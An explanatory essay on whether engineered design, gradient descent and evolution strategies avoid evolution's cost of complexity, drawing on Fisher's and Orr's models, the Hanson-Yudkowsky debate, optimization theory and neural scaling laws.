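# Whether designed and gradient-based improvement escapes evolution's cost of complexity

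## The cost of complexity in evolution and the argument that design avoids it

The cost of complexity is a prediction from evolutionary theory that an organism adapts more slowly the more traits natural selection acts on at once. The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr named it in 2000, building on a geometric model that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher had published in 1930. Adaptation slows because a random change that improves one trait of a complex organism will probably disturb others, and the more traits it could disturb, the less likely it is to help on balance.

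Some people expect artificial intelligence to face the same difficulty. AI systems already help to build their successors, and if each generation is more complex than the last, improvements may become harder to find. Others reply that evolution is a poor guide because engineers and training algorithms have tools that natural selection lacks. How well that reply holds up depends on what causes the cost of complexity.

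### Mutation, selection and pleiotropy

A mutation is a change in an organism's genes that occurs at random, whether or not it would help the organism. Selection acts on mutations only after they occur, through differences in survival and reproduction. Carriers of a helpful mutation leave more offspring, so the mutation can spread until every member of the population has it. Biologists then call it fixed.

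Most genes affect more than one trait, so a single mutation can change several traits at once. Biologists call this pleiotropy. For example, a mutation that lengthens an animal's legs might also thin its bones, increase how much food it needs and delay its maturity.

### Fisher's model

Fisher represented an organism with n traits as a point in n-dimensional space. The optimum, the best combination of traits for the organism's surroundings, is a point at distance z from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of reading-group notes from Ghent University, points out that a random direction almost surely has some component along every axis. Every mutation in the model therefore affects every trait, an assumption called universal pleiotropy.

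The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. For very small steps the chance is almost one half, since the organism is about as likely to move inwards as outwards. In three dimensions the chance is ½(1 − r/2z), so a step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum helps 47.5% of the time. When n is large, the chance becomes

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value.

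The √n comes from geometry. A step of length r, at angle θ to the line from organism to optimum, shortens the distance z between them by about r cos θ − r²/2z. The first term is progress along the line, and the second is a penalty for drifting sideways. A random step is spread over all n axes, so cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size. Progress therefore shrinks as the number of traits grows, while the penalty stays the same.

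If r/z = 0.1, the penalty is 0.005z. With 100 traits, the typical headway is 0.01z, so a mutation helps only if its headway is more than half a standard deviation above average. With 10,000 traits, the typical headway is 0.001z, and the threshold rises to five standard deviations. The chance of improvement is about 44% at n = 10, 31% at n = 100, 6% at n = 1,000 and 3 in 10 million at n = 10,000.

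Smaller mutations don't fully solve the problem. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must evolve in small steps, but a mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears by chance before it can spread, as the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1983. Medium-sized mutations therefore contribute the most to adaptation.

### Orr's result

Orr combined Fisher's geometry with Kimura's point to calculate the rate of adaptation. The rate is the product of four factors: the supply of mutations, the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads, and the distance gained by one that spreads. All but the supply fall as the number of traits, n, increases. The distance gained shrinks as 1/√n. The chance of spreading does too, because it is roughly twice the mutation's fitness advantage, which is proportional to the distance gained. Together these two factors reduce the rate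 by 1/n, and the falling chance that a mutation helps, which Fisher identified, reduces it further.

*Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* has the full derivation, which ends in

dw/dt ≈ −(4r²/n) M(x) w ln w, with x = r√n / 2z.

Here w is fitness, which lies between 0 and 1, so ln w is negative and the rate is positive. The factor M(x) falls as x rises. Since x grows with n, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. Under the formula, with r/z = 0.1 and equal fitness, an organism with 100 traits adapts about 18 times more slowly than one with 10, and an organism with 1,000 traits adapts about 2,000 times more slowly than the one with 10.

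Complex organisms still adapt more slowly when mutation size can adjust. The best mutation size corresponds to x ≈ 0.95 for any number of traits n, so the best r shrinks as 1/√n. Putting that r back into the formula gives a top speed that falls as 1/n². The effective number of traits, however, may be far smaller than a count of an organism's parts.

How much of this happens in nature is unclear. Welch and Waxman (2003) wrote in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* that there was little evidence either way. They altered the model to try to remove the cost, but their changes reduced it only to a limited extent. The mathematical result is therefore robust within this family of models, but it is much less certain that it applies to real organisms.

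Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, caution that Fisher's assumption that a mutation has the same total length however many traits it affects appears to have less empirical support than the alternative, in which a mutation shifts each trait by a fixed typical amount. Under the alternative, r grows as √n, so the odds that a mutation helps worsen faster. A 44% chance at 10 traits falls to 6% at 100, instead of 31% under Fisher's assumption. They also found that complexity in the sense of more traits does not in general mean more fitness peaks (combinations of mutations that no single further mutation improves) in landscapes built from Fisher's model. Even an organism with one trait can have a landscape with many peaks, because two mutations that each help alone may overshoot the optimum together.

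### Where the cost comes from

Several features of the model contribute to the slowdown, and a tool that removes one may leave the others in place.

The most obvious reason for the cost is that mutations are random in direction. An organism that could step straight towards the optimum would gain the full distance r with every mutation, whether it had 10 traits or 10,000. A random mutation in an organism with n traits gains about r/√n when it helps, and it often does harm.

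Another is coupling, where changing one part of the system alters how other parts work. Universal pleiotropy is the most extreme form. Welch and Waxman tried to reduce the cost through changes that included modular pleiotropy, in which each mutation affects only a small group of traits, but they had limited success. Modularity prevents some side effects, but the organism still needs just as much improvement. If the shortfall is spread evenly over 100 traits, perfecting one of them removes only one hundredth of the squared distance to the optimum.

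Finally, every intermediate step must survive selection. In Orr's version of the model, a harmful mutation never becomes fixed. If a mutation greatly improves one trait but damages two others enough to be harmful overall, selection removes it before later mutations can repair the damage. The same rule can keep a population on a low fitness peak when the path to a higher one passes through lower fitness.

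This last constraint, which keeps evolution close to designs that already work, is also what lets it find complicated ones. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, observes that randomly altering a working clock is much more likely to produce another working clock than randomly assembling gears is. Working designs tend to lie near other working designs, though Miconi calls this a reasonable inference and not a logical necessity. A designer who moves far from existing designs needs another way to find complicated ones that work.

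### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument about human research. Their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect they called the complexity brake.

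Their main example was the brain, which they contrasted with a computer's memory in a passage reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but they argued that evolution has refined each structure and circuit of the brain individually, so understanding one gives limited help with the next. They also thought that breakthroughs come irregularly and cannot be scheduled. In extracts included in *Existential risk from AI*, they concluded that nobody can write the software that would set off an explosion in machine intelligence without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition.

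That premise has not held up, because developers built today's large language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes to machine intelligence that the essay considered: understanding the brain, copying it, and building intelligence from scratch. It notes that Allen expected the brake to operate on the last route too. AI Impacts judged that the essay did not offer enough support to evaluate its claims about the pace of research. Settling whether machine intelligence will arrive by a given date would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI, beyond the claim that progress is slow and the distance long.

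Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title the essay played on and had not answered its arguments. Kurzweil's main reply on the brain is that its design has to fit in the genome, which holds far too little information to specify every circuit separately. He argues that much of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns, each of which needs to be explained only once.

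This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is a separate puzzle, but it is weaker evidence that the system is easy to improve. When a short set of instructions produces a large structure, each instruction affects many parts of the result. This is pleiotropy again, and it can make the instructions hard to edit.

Allen's complexity brake is also a different claim from Orr's cost of complexity. Orr's claim is that adaptation slows because it relies on random changes, which often fail to help. Allen was describing scientists who already understand a good deal but progress more slowly because each further piece of understanding takes more effort. Foresight seems to avoid Orr's cost, but if Allen and Greaves were right, it becomes harder to achieve as the system grows.

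### The 2008 debate about evolution and design

The most direct statement of the case for design appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published three years before Allen's essay. It collects blog posts, most of them from 2008, in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debate whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Of the two, only Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement.

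Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats evolution and human intelligence as two ways of hitting a very small target in a very large space of possible designs. Car parts put together at random would almost never make a vehicle. Natural selection and engineers both find the rare arrangements that work, but engineers find them much faster. According to Yudkowsky, selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a new complex design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

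Another of the posts, "Surprised by Brains", offers an explanation through an imaginary dialogue set at the dawn of humanity. A believer and a sceptic who have watched evolution for billions of years are arguing about human brains. The sceptic cannot see how a brain could improve designs any faster, since finding out whether a change is good takes millions of real-world tests. The believer replies that a brain can use abstraction to learn about untried designs from the quality of a few others, and then jump to a much better design. The jump uses knowledge about direction and skips intermediates that would not have worked.

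Yudkowsky also argued that selection improves organisms, but organisms have only rarely improved selection itself, with the evolution of sex as one exception. Similarly, human science builds on itself while the underlying brain stays the same. An AI that could redesign its own methods of design would have no such fixed layer, and Yudkowsky expected its progress over time to look completely different from anything in Earth's history.

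Hanson did not dispute that engineers work faster than natural selection, but objected to the idea that changes in the method of improvement drive the great accelerations. Hanson argued that such a pattern should appear in the historical record and mostly does not. For instance, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming came from a slow build-up of knowledge about plants and animals. Hanson also argued that a machine able to rewrite itself need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

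Hanson's other example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help the team build better tools, and he foresaw in some detail what they would look like. The team nevertheless lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. If that is right, designers with foresight can identify a promising region of the design space but may still have to do most of the work there by trial and error.

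Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. For example, a new breed of wolf that hunted 20% better but burned 10% more energy would displace the old breed, and there would then be fewer wolves. Hanson responded that a theory with no useful link to the historical record needs some other data to support it.

The exchange leaves open whether design avoids the cost of complexity. The programmer's afternoon shows that design is much faster than evolution at a given level of complexity, but not that design keeps its speed as complexity rises. A designer could be a million times faster than natural selection at both 10 parts and 10,000 parts, and still slow down by the same proportion as natural selection does between the two.

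In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky considered the objection that each equal step of improvement might demand exponentially more rewriting. He answered that selection pressure on the human lineage stayed roughly constant, and that humans do not seem to have taken exponentially longer for each step. This evidence comes from one lineage, and the argument requires some way of telling when two steps are equal. In his later reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky drew on the biologist George Williams to argue that nobody has a good measure of evolutionary progress, which makes the earlier answer hard to check. Yudkowsky presented the comparison with evolution as an analogy, useful at best for qualitative predictions. He returned to the matter in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he identified the returns on reinvested cognitive work as the key issue.

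### Training, and the proposed escapes

Since 2008 the argument has gained a concrete subject in AI systems, most of which are now neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large one has billions. To train a network, a computer runs it on examples and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the network does on them. It then calculates the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. The computer shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. In the comparison with Fisher's model, the parameters are the n dimensions, and a lower loss corresponds to being closer to the optimum.

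Developers also change many things that have no gradient in this sense, such as the code, the choice of data, the layout of the network and the training method. For those they depend on judgement and experiment. The tools that might spare AI development the cost of complexity therefore work at different levels:

- Gradients supply the direction that mutations lack, for the parameters at least.
- Foresight is the ability to predict what a change will do before making it or fully testing it. It can supply direction where there is no gradient, and can warn of side effects.
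- Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so that later changes are easier. Its target is coupling.
- Retraining from scratch produces a new model that does not have to grow out of the old one through a series of working versions.
- Large design jumps, or non-local changes, go directly to a distant design without passing through working intermediates.

A designer's tools also depend on one another. In Fisher's model, long jumps in random directions are the changes least likely to help. With only 100 traits, a random step as long as the distance to the optimum has less than one chance in a million of helping. Long jumps therefore let a designer avoid the cost of complexity only if the designer already has a good idea of where the optimum is.

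## What following a gradient changes

In Fisher's model, most of a random step is perpendicular to the direction of the optimum. A gradient avoids this waste because it gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest, taking every parameter into account. It would help little, though, if computing it took a separate trial for each of the n parameters, or if training needed many more steps as n grew.

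### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to find the slopes is to nudge each parameter in turn and measure how much the loss changes. With n parameters, that takes n + 1 runs of the model, so a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion runs for each small step.

Backpropagation, the standard method, finds all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the computer runs the model and stores the result of every operation. In the backward pass, it starts at the loss and works back through the operations. At each one, it already has the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and it multiplies this by how fast the output changes with each input to get the slope with respect to that input. If a value feeds into several later operations, the computer adds up their contributions.

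Suppose the loss is a × b × c, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4. The forward pass computes u = ab = 6 and then uc = 24. In the backward pass, the slope for u is c, or 4, and the slope for c is u, or 6. The slope for a is then 4 × b = 12, and the slope for b is 4 × a = 8. The computer calculates the slope for u once and uses it for both a and b. For a product of n numbers, finding each slope separately takes about n² multiplications, while backpropagation takes a number proportional to n.

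*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the general result. If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, a computer can compute the function's value and its entire gradient in at most C × T operations. The constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on n or on how the program is arranged. The bound holds because the backward pass handles each link between operations only once, and each operation has only a few inputs.

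*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5 in many cases. The difference hardly matters for a large network, since the alternative to a constant is a factor of n.

The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the stored results of the forward pass. Developers can save memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest. The efficiency also doesn't extend to a full description of the curvature, meaning how each slope changes as each parameter changes. That description has n² entries and takes about n times as much computation as running the function.

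### How many steps it takes

The standard guarantee applies to convex functions, which are bowl-shaped: a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The function must also be smooth, which here means that its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance moved. If gradient descent starts at x₀ and uses a step size of 1/L, then after T steps the loss exceeds its minimum by at most

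L‖x₀ − x*‖² / 2T,

where x* is the lowest point and ‖x₀ − x*‖ is the distance to it. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves this bound, and also gives a more direct argument that yields a bound four times as large.

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, so a function of ten parameters and a function of ten billion have the same guarantee if L and the starting distance are the same.

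However, the starting distance and L may both change with the number of parameters, n. If each parameter starts one unit from its best value, the squared distance is n. L can also grow when parameters act together. For example, the function (x₁ + … + xₙ)² has a curvature of 2n along the direction in which all parameters increase equally. The bound therefore does not depend on n directly, but it can still depend on n indirectly through coupling.

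Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* also covers some non-convex functions whose slope stays steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. On these functions, gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss at every step, and n again does not appear in the formula. Sufficiently wide networks satisfy a local version of this steepness condition, so the theory is relevant to real training, though it does not guarantee the result for any particular network.

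Without gradients, the number of steps needed can again grow with n. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), later published with Vladimir Spokoiny, Nesterov analysed a method that picks a random direction, measures the slope along it from two nearby points, and moves in proportion to that slope. On average the moves follow the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the function, but each one is mostly noise, with an expected squared length about n times that of the true gradient. The steps must be about n times smaller to control the noise, so on smooth problems the method needs up to about n times as many steps as gradient descent.

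A cleverer method could not avoid this penalty in general. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved that any method using only function values needs on the order of

n × min(n, √(LR²/ε))

evaluations in the worst case, where R is a limit on how far away the minimum can be and ε is the error allowed. The result holds even if the answers are exact and the method can do unlimited computation between queries. The best gradient methods need about √(LR²/ε) gradients, so at moderate accuracy the lack of a gradient costs a factor of n. The n inside the minimum is there because some functions are simple enough to reconstruct completely. A quadratic function, for instance, is fixed by (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 of its values.

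This result describes the worst case, and some problems are easier. Gasnikov and colleagues report that the penalty falls to about √n when R limits the sum of the parameters' distances from their best values instead of the straight-line distance. Results in practice can also look much better than the worst case. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters by scoring randomly altered copies. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can improve this way even when every altered copy scores worse than the original.

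### Two methods on the same bowl

The difference can be large, for example when the loss is half the squared distance from the lowest point, which makes a bowl that curves equally in every direction.

A basic mutate-and-select rule adds a random step to all the parameters and keeps the result only if the loss falls. Its speed follows from Fisher's geometry. Let r be the length of the step, z the distance to the bottom and x = r√n / 2z, as in Fisher's formula. When n is large, a trial shortens the distance by an average fraction of

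(2x/n)(φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and failed trials count as zero. This is largest at x ≈ 0.61, where it is about 0.2/n and about 27% of trials succeed. Halving the distance therefore takes about 3.4n trials, which is 3,400 for a thousand parameters and 3.4 billion for a billion.

A computer can keep every improvement it finds, so it already does better than natural selection in Orr's model, where the top speed of adaptation falls as 1/n², partly because chance eliminates many helpful mutations. Keeping every improvement removes one factor of n.

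Gradient descent removes the other. At any point on this bowl, the gradient points away from the bottom, and its length equals the distance to the bottom. Subtracting the gradient therefore reaches the bottom in one step, whether n is ten or a billion.

Most losses curve more in some directions than in others. Suppose the bowl's curvature is 100 in the steepest direction and 1 in the shallowest. The ratio of the two, 100, is called the condition number. Gradient descent has to use one step size for all directions, even though they need very different ones. With step size γ, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − γλ. The best fixed step size is 2/101. It multiplies the error by 99/101 in the shallow direction and by −99/101 in the steep one, where each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side.

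At that rate, halving the distance takes about 35 steps. With the smaller step size of 1/L, it takes about 69. Neither figure depends on n, as long as the condition number stays at 100.

Stretching the bowl also slows the mutate-and-select rule. In *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES*, Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) proved that such a rule cannot shorten the distance by more than a fraction of about 1/n per trial in the long run. In their experiments, with up to 10,000 dimensions, its rate of progress was within about a factor of ten of the smallest curvature divided by the sum of all curvatures. If half the directions have curvature 1 and half have curvature 100, halving the distance at the rate given by that ratio would take about 35n trials, compared with 35 gradient steps.

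### What a gradient leaves in place

The condition number need not stay at 100 as a system grows. Consider the loss

½(x₁² + … + xₙ²) + ½(x₁ + … + xₙ)².

The first part pulls each parameter towards zero, and the second penalises their total. If some parameters rise while others fall so that the total stays the same, the curvature is 1. If they all rise together, it is n + 1. The condition number is therefore n + 1, and gradient descent with the best fixed step size needs about 0.35n steps to halve the distance from an unfavourable starting point, or about 350 steps with 1,000 parameters. Coupling brings back a slowdown proportional to n, even though the gradient is exact and takes little compute.

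Knowing more about the problem can remove this cost. Someone who knew the two curvatures could take one step of size 1/(n + 1) and another of size 1, and reach the bottom in two steps. Gasnikov and colleagues present the main theme of Nesterov's work as exploiting structure in this way, so that bounds on methods that use only a function's values and slopes need not apply.

Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983 needs less knowledge. It uses information from earlier steps, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly with the square root of the condition number. However, it is more sensitive to errors in the gradient. In the analysis Gasnikov and colleagues describe, these errors add a fixed amount to the final loss under ordinary gradient descent, but their effect can grow in proportion to the number of steps under the accelerated method. This matters for neural networks because training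 normally estimates each gradient from a small sample of the data.

Another limit is that a gradient gives only the slope at one point, with no information about deeper valleys elsewhere. With small steps, gradient descent settles where the slope is zero, which may be far above the lowest point. A population can get stuck on a low fitness peak in much the same way. The slope is also a reliable guide only over distances too short for it to change much, so a gradient alone cannot justify a large step.

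Some objectives have no usable gradient. Backpropagation needs a record of the operations that produced the objective's value, and a physical measurement or an outside simulation package does not supply one. Much of what AI developers care about also lacks a usable gradient, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user finds an answer helpful. Developers can train on a substitute that has a gradient, such as the loss on predicting text, but training then optimizes the substitute instead of the original goal. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This in effect estimates a gradient from samples. Qiu and colleagues note that the estimates are very noisy when the reward comes only after a long series of steps.

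Gradients for different tasks can also conflict. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses, and suppose that training takes a small step of size γ to reduce the sum. The first task's loss changes by about

−γ(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂).

The product g₁·g₂ is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. If it is negative enough to outweigh ‖g₁‖², the step worsens performance on the first task, which is close to pleiotropy. Unlike mutation, gradient descent accounts for both the harm and the benefit before each step, but it cannot remove the trade-off. If one task needs a parameter to be 1 and the other needs it to be −1, gradient descent can at best find a compromise. If training covers only the second task, the gradient doesn't account for harm to the first, which is how networks forget earlier abilities.

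Researchers disagree about how much these conflicts slow training. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reported better results on several sets of tasks after removing the part of each task's gradient that opposed another's. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the losses worked as well as or better than such methods if training also used standard stabilization techniques. This suggests that conflict was not the main obstacle in the cases tested, or at least that removing it at each step was not the solution.

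### Diminishing returns to size

A developer who could always find the best settings for a network would still face diminishing returns from making it larger. The evidence comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas, usually power laws, that relate a model's loss to its size, data or the computing power used to train it. If the loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, each halving of the loss requires multiplying N by the same factor. If that factor is 10, the first halving takes 10 times the original number of parameters and the second takes 100 times the original number.

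In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an explanation for the exponent. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face vary mainly in a few ways, such as lighting, angle and expression. Let d be the number of independent ways the data vary. In the theory, a network divides this d-dimensional space into regions and fits a simple function in each.

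If the number of regions grows in proportion to N, the width of each region shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line fit to a smooth curve has an error proportional to the square of the width, so the error shrinks as N^(−2/d). The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

With d = 40, the loss falls as N^(−0.1), so halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many parameters. In general the factor is 2^(d/4), which is 32 for d = 20 and about a million for d = 80. In this theory, d counts the dimensions of the data rather than the network's parameters. Gradients make it easy to adjust a billion parameters, but the number needed may still rise exponentially with the complexity of what the network has to learn.

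Sharma and Kaplan's best support came from small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could vary d and compare it with the measured exponent. Language models are a harder test because the exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which would imply a d of about 53 and 9,000 times more parameters for each halving. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.34, which would imply a d of about 12 and 8 times more parameters. Part of the difference is that Hoffmann and colleagues first subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The theory can fit either exponent with a different d, so it is hard to test without a separate, reliable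 measurement of d.

More recent work has mostly looked for other explanations of the exponent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces it to the way networks store more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. In the paper's model, this overlap makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the network's width for a broad range of data, and several families of open language models roughly follow this pattern. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so the loss falls as about N^(−1/3). This is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, and the derivation does not use d.

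Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model trained on natural text. They derived the exponent for the amount of data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula matched results from small models trained on two collections of text. It does not cover the number of parameters, so it does not test Sharma and Kaplan's formula for model size. But it does show that properties of the data other than d can set the rate of diminishing returns.

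## Random perturbation of networks with billions of parameters

In the worst case, a method without gradients needs about n times as many evaluations as a method with them, or billions of times as many for a large language model. Yet since 2025, researchers have improved models of this size by testing about 30 randomly altered copies per step. They used evolution strategies, a family of methods dating back to the 1960s. The original version made one altered copy of a design and kept the better of the two, like the mutate-and-select rule on the bowl. The modern version scores many copies and moves in a direction that combines them all, without adopting any single copy.

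### The algorithm

The version that Qiu and colleagues used starts from a trained model, the parent, with d parameters. Each step goes as follows:

1. The computer draws N lists of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N. Each list has one number per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It makes N copies of the parent and adds σεᵢ to the parameters of copy i, where σ sets the size of the noise.
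3. Each copy attempts a set of problems and receives a reward Rᵢ, such as the share it solves.
4. The computer subtracts the average reward from each Rᵢ and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised score Zᵢ.
5. It discards the copies and adds (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) to the parent's parameters, where α sets the step size.

Each update moves the parent's parameters towards the noise added to copies with above-average rewards and away from the noise added to copies with below-average rewards. The method needs no backward pass, so it uses much less memory than backpropagation, and the reward does not have to be differentiable.

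Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, changing every parameter and using 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with a few million parameters at most. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points with evolution strategies and about 21 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Both methods had the same number of evaluations of training problems. On Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 31% to 67% with evolution strategies and to 54% with GRPO.

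### Improvement from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues studied what happens to the copies during such runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, for 500 steps each. Every step used 30 copies with σ = 0.001, and every copy attempted the same 800 problems. At first, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a 60,000-parameter image classifier that started from random parameters.

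The copies get worse because of curvature in the reward landscape. Early in a run, the landscape around the parent is fairly flat, and noise raises the reward about as often as it lowers it. As training proceeds, the parent climbs onto something like a ridge, where almost any large random change lowers the reward. Late in the Sudoku run, the typical copy scored several standard deviations below the parent.

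A copy that performs worse than its parent is still useful, because the update depends only on how the copies compare with one another. With billions of parameters, random noise has almost the same length every time, so all 30 copies land at nearly the same distance from the parent and lose a similar amount of reward to curvature. Subtracting the average reward removes this shared loss. If the parent solves 80% of the problems and two copies solve 70% and 74%, they fall 2 points below and 2 points above their average of 72%. The update moves the parent towards the noise of the 74% copy and away from that of the 70% copy.

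Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at several noise sizes to check that these comparisons are reliable. Directions that did relatively well at a large size, where every copy was worse than the parent, also tended to do relatively well at a small size.

Smaller noise produces more copies that beat the parent, but runs with noise four to ten times smaller made significantly less progress. A tiny change in the parameters can change whether a model solves a particular problem, and these abrupt changes obscure the small differences between nearby copies.

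The rest of the explanation is averaging. Each copy's noise has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. In the simplest model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, where the reward is locally a straight slope, the update moves the parent an expected distance α along the gradient, however many copies there are. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a length of about α√((d − 1)/N). The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

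√((d − 1)/N),

or about 15,000 for 7 billion parameters and 30 copies. With one copy, it would be about 84,000.

Following only the best copy gives up this advantage. Dailey and colleagues tried this in one experiment, scaling the best copy's noise to the length of a normal update at each step. The model improved, but significantly less than it did with the weighted average. The straight-slope model gives a rough estimate of the difference. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy's noise has a component of about 2.04 along the gradient. Scaling the noise to the length of the averaged update multiplies this component by α/√30, which leaves 0.37α instead of α. Following only the best copy discards the other 29 measurements, including those of the worst copies, which are just as informative about which directions to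 avoid.

### Why so much noise does not ruin the model

A step that goes 15,000 units sideways for every unit forwards looks ruinous. On a curved landscape, however, the average change in reward per step is roughly

αρ‖g‖ − (α²/2N) tr Q,

according to Dailey and colleagues. The gain, αρ‖g‖, comes from moving along the gradient. Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's steepness, and ρ measures how closely the copies' rewards track their movement along it, from 0 to 1. The rest is the penalty for sideways movement, in which tr Q is the sum of the downward curvatures in all d directions. A direction in which the reward is flat adds nothing to that sum, so the parent can drift along it at no cost.

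Suppose the reward curves equally in 3,000 directions and not at all in the other 7 billion or so. The sideways movement spreads evenly over all directions, so the harmful part, which lies along those 3,000, has a length of only α√(3,000/30), or 10α. The harm depends on the number of directions in which change substantially affects the reward. This number, called the effective dimension, can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Dailey and colleagues measure it as (tr Q)²/tr(Q²), which equals 3,000 in this example and would equal d if the reward curved equally in all directions.

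The effective dimension also cannot be tiny if every copy scores lower than the parent. In their model, at the best noise size, the copies' average reward is at most √d/2 standard deviations below the parent's, where d is the effective dimension. If d is 4, the gap is at most one standard deviation, and several of the 30 copies would normally score higher than the parent. If d is 100, the gap can be up to five standard deviations.

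*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that nearly all directions behave as if flat for the task in training. If every direction were flat, the parent would take a random walk, and its expected squared distance from the start after T steps would be α²Td/N. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps, and the measured distance was 87.3. Over 500 steps, the squared distance grew within 4% of the predicted rate for both this model and a Llama model. Directions with slight curvature could still look flat over runs of this length.

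Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, has a low effective dimension. *Neural Thickets* (2026), a study of the parameter space around pretrained models, cites findings that fine-tuning often succeeds within a surprisingly small random subspace of the parameters, and that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

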